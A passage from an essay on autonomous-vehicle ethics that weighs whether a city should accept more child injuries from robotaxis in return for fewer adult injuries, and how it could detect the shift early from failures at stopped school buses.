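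*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* is about healthcare, but it offers a reason to side with Koopman. It argues that a better overall result isn't enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that are already disadvantaged. The children in this example are more vulnerable than the adults and have no say in where robotaxis operate. But the eight adults matter too, and some of them may be disabled or elderly. A small rise in total injuries seems acceptable to avoid shifting danger onto children, but the case for accepting it gets weaker as the number of extra adult injuries grows.

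A real city would struggle to know which row of the table it was in. A rise from 10 injured children to 14 could easily be chance, and more children would be injured if the city waited several years for clearer data. It could find out much sooner from the failure rate at stopped school buses, discussed earlier.
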